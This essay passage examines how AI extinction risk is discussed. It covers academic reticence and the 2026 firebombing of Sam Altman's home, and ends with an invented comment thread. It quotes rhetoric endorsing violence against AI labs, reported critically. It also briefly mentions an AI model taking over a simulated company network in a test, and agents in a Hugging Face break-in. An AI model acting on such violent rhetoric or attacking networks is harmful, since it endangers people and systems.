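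The climate comparison doesn't show that AI experts are understating the danger too. Climate scientists could check their projections against measurements of the sea, and nobody has a similar record for AI takeovers. AI safety researchers also face mixed pressures. A professor of machine learning may fear looking dramatic, but a LessWrong user has an audience that expects to hear about extinction and rewards people who estimate its probability. Brysse and colleagues' argument probably applies best to documents that many academics have to agree on, such as the International AI Safety Report.

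Academics working on AI had further reasons to say little. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They suggested four reasons:

- The problem involves so many people, now and in the future, that a single researcher can hardly take it on.
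- Computer scientists had no tradition of writing about the harm their work might do.
- Most of the relevant work also helps with smaller safety problems, so researchers explain it in those terms.
- The idea first became popular as science fiction, and sensational press coverage put some academics off.

Only the last of these reasons has to do with embarrassment. The third is especially easy to misread, because a researcher who worries about extinction may publish a paper on self-driving cars that never mentions it. Critch and Krueger gave their own impressions and hadn't surveyed anyone, but they listed impaired discussion of the subject as a hazard in its own right, alongside unsafe races to develop AI.

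Their own report is a good example of a calm text by a worried author. It is dry and technical, and its preface says its main purpose isn't to argue that an existential catastrophe is likely. Krueger now considers human extinction more likely than not unless governments change course. His estimate may have risen since 2020, but a reader who judged it by the report's tone would probably have guessed much too low.

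### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It set fire to the gate but injured nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Many people already thought the argument about AI had become too heated, and they now disagreed about whom to blame.

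Several claims that people repeat about the case are still allegations. Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama threw the firebomb, threatened to burn down the headquarters and kill everyone inside, and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that, according to the federal complaint, he also had a document about a plan to kill Altman and about humanity's "impending extinction". ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

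Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that the police also wondered whether he had help and were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. That is thin evidence of a conspiracy. Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two other people over a gunshot near Altman's home. Fortune wrote that week that it was unclear whether they had been aiming at it, and they reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

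The evidence about motive is suggestive. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes an essay from Moreno-Gama's Substack that warns of human extinction and praises the warrior willing to kill for his ideas. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, says that he posted 34 messages on its public Discord server over about two years and had no other role in the group. The Decoder's headline says that fear of extinction "likely" drove "the man who firebombed" the house, which presents his guilt as settled before any trial. Even if he did it, a court may have to decide how much his illness contributed.

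Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advised the White House on AI, wrote on X that "the doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite". San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked people to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI, without naming a side. Altman first linked the attack to a critical magazine profile he called "incendiary", then withdrew the word. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) quotes his appeal to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

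Campaigners condemned the attack at once. Sharon Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that both groups denied the suspect had ever been a member. Clare Duffy's CNN article, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, describes how quickly the larger safety organisations distanced themselves. Common Dreams' *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO* (2026) quotes Stop AI's statement that it does not condone "any violence whatsoever". The same article also reports that, the previous November, someone once associated with Stop AI had reportedly expressed interest in physically harming OpenAI's staff, and that the company had locked down its headquarters.

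Some X users answered Krishnan by pointing out that AI executives have also said their technology could cause a disaster. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames only the critics, but it doesn't show that such talk is harmless. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risks, said in an interview that he didn't think it appropriate to blame the safety community. He added that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be an ongoing effort.

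The reporter Eva Roytburg (2026), in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house*, found that comments on Instagram and TikTok generally approved of the attack. "Finally some good news on my feed," one person wrote. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes similar jokes from Reddit and Instagram, and contrasts them with the condemnation from people who work on AI. Neither article counts the comments, so we can't tell how common the approval was, and people who joke about a firebombing may not want one to happen.

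The approving comments that Roytburg and Transformer quote don't mention extinction. Alex Hanna, who studies the social effects of AI, told Roytburg that most people angry at AI are ordinary consumers who feel companies broke their promises. Other hostility has local causes. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and he found a note reading "No data centers". The police had not announced a suspect or a motive. People can evidently hate AI companies without sharing the safety community's fears, so warnings of extinction can't explain all the anger.

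One case can't show whether warnings of extinction make violence more likely. In October 2025, 20 per cent of Americans told YouGov that AI was very likely to destroy humanity. That is roughly 50 million adults, almost none of whom have attacked anyone, so belief in the danger is almost useless for predicting who will turn violent. But the warnings could still be dangerous if they push even a handful of unstable people towards violence. Transformer's article notes that decades of warnings about climate change haven't led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. The comparison is encouraging, but climate change is slower, and fewer people believe that a few named oil executives could end the world within years.

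Some statements are riskier than others. "There is a 10 per cent chance of extinction" contains no call to action. According to Transformer, the campaigner John Sherman said on a podcast that the right response to the AI race was to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down". The Center for AI Safety had hired him about two weeks before clips of the remarks came to light, and parted ways with him over them. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the labs down. The Center could object to his words and still believe that AI might kill everyone, because the words' likely effect on a listener has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

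### An invented exchange

The six invented comments below show how a thread that starts with a claim about AI can stop being about that claim within minutes.

1. "Britain's AI Security Institute gave a model ten tries at taking over a simulated company network, and it managed three. I'd say there's a 10 per cent chance we lose control of something like that by 2036." This comment is about the risk, although the writer doesn't explain how a hacking test leads to the 10 per cent.

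2. "You'd order lunch in the same voice. Nobody who believed that would be sitting here typing." The thread leaves the risk here. The second writer had a much better objection available, which is that the model was following instructions to attack and the network had no defenders.

3. "I've barely slept since July. My daughter is four. How can you joke about this?" The first writer now tries to prove that the fear is real. This accepts the change of subject, because even complete sincerity wouldn't support the 10 per cent.

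4. "And there's the doomer meltdown. Get some help." The second writer has now objected to too little emotion and too much of it, and has still said nothing about the test.

5. "Pure copium. You'd have stood on the beach admiring the tsunami." A third person returns the insult. The comparison also assumes that the wave is coming, which is the point in dispute.

6. "This is why nobody listens to either side. Can everyone please calm down?" The complaint about manners is fair. But if everyone does calm down and leaves, nobody will have answered the first comment.

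The thread would be easiest to bring back to the test right after the second comment. The first writer could reply, "Suppose I don't believe a word of it. The model still got through three times. What do you think is wrong with the test?" This drops the argument about sincerity, which the writer couldn't have won, and invites the objection about instructions and defenders.

After the sixth comment, a newcomer could write, "The model in that test was instructed to attack, and nobody was guarding the network. What test result would change either of your numbers?" The sceptic might ask for an attack on a real company that no one had ordered. The first writer could bring up the break-in at Hugging Face, and the sceptic could answer that OpenAI had left its safeguards off and that people did contain the agents. They would then be arguing about whether people could also contain a more capable system.
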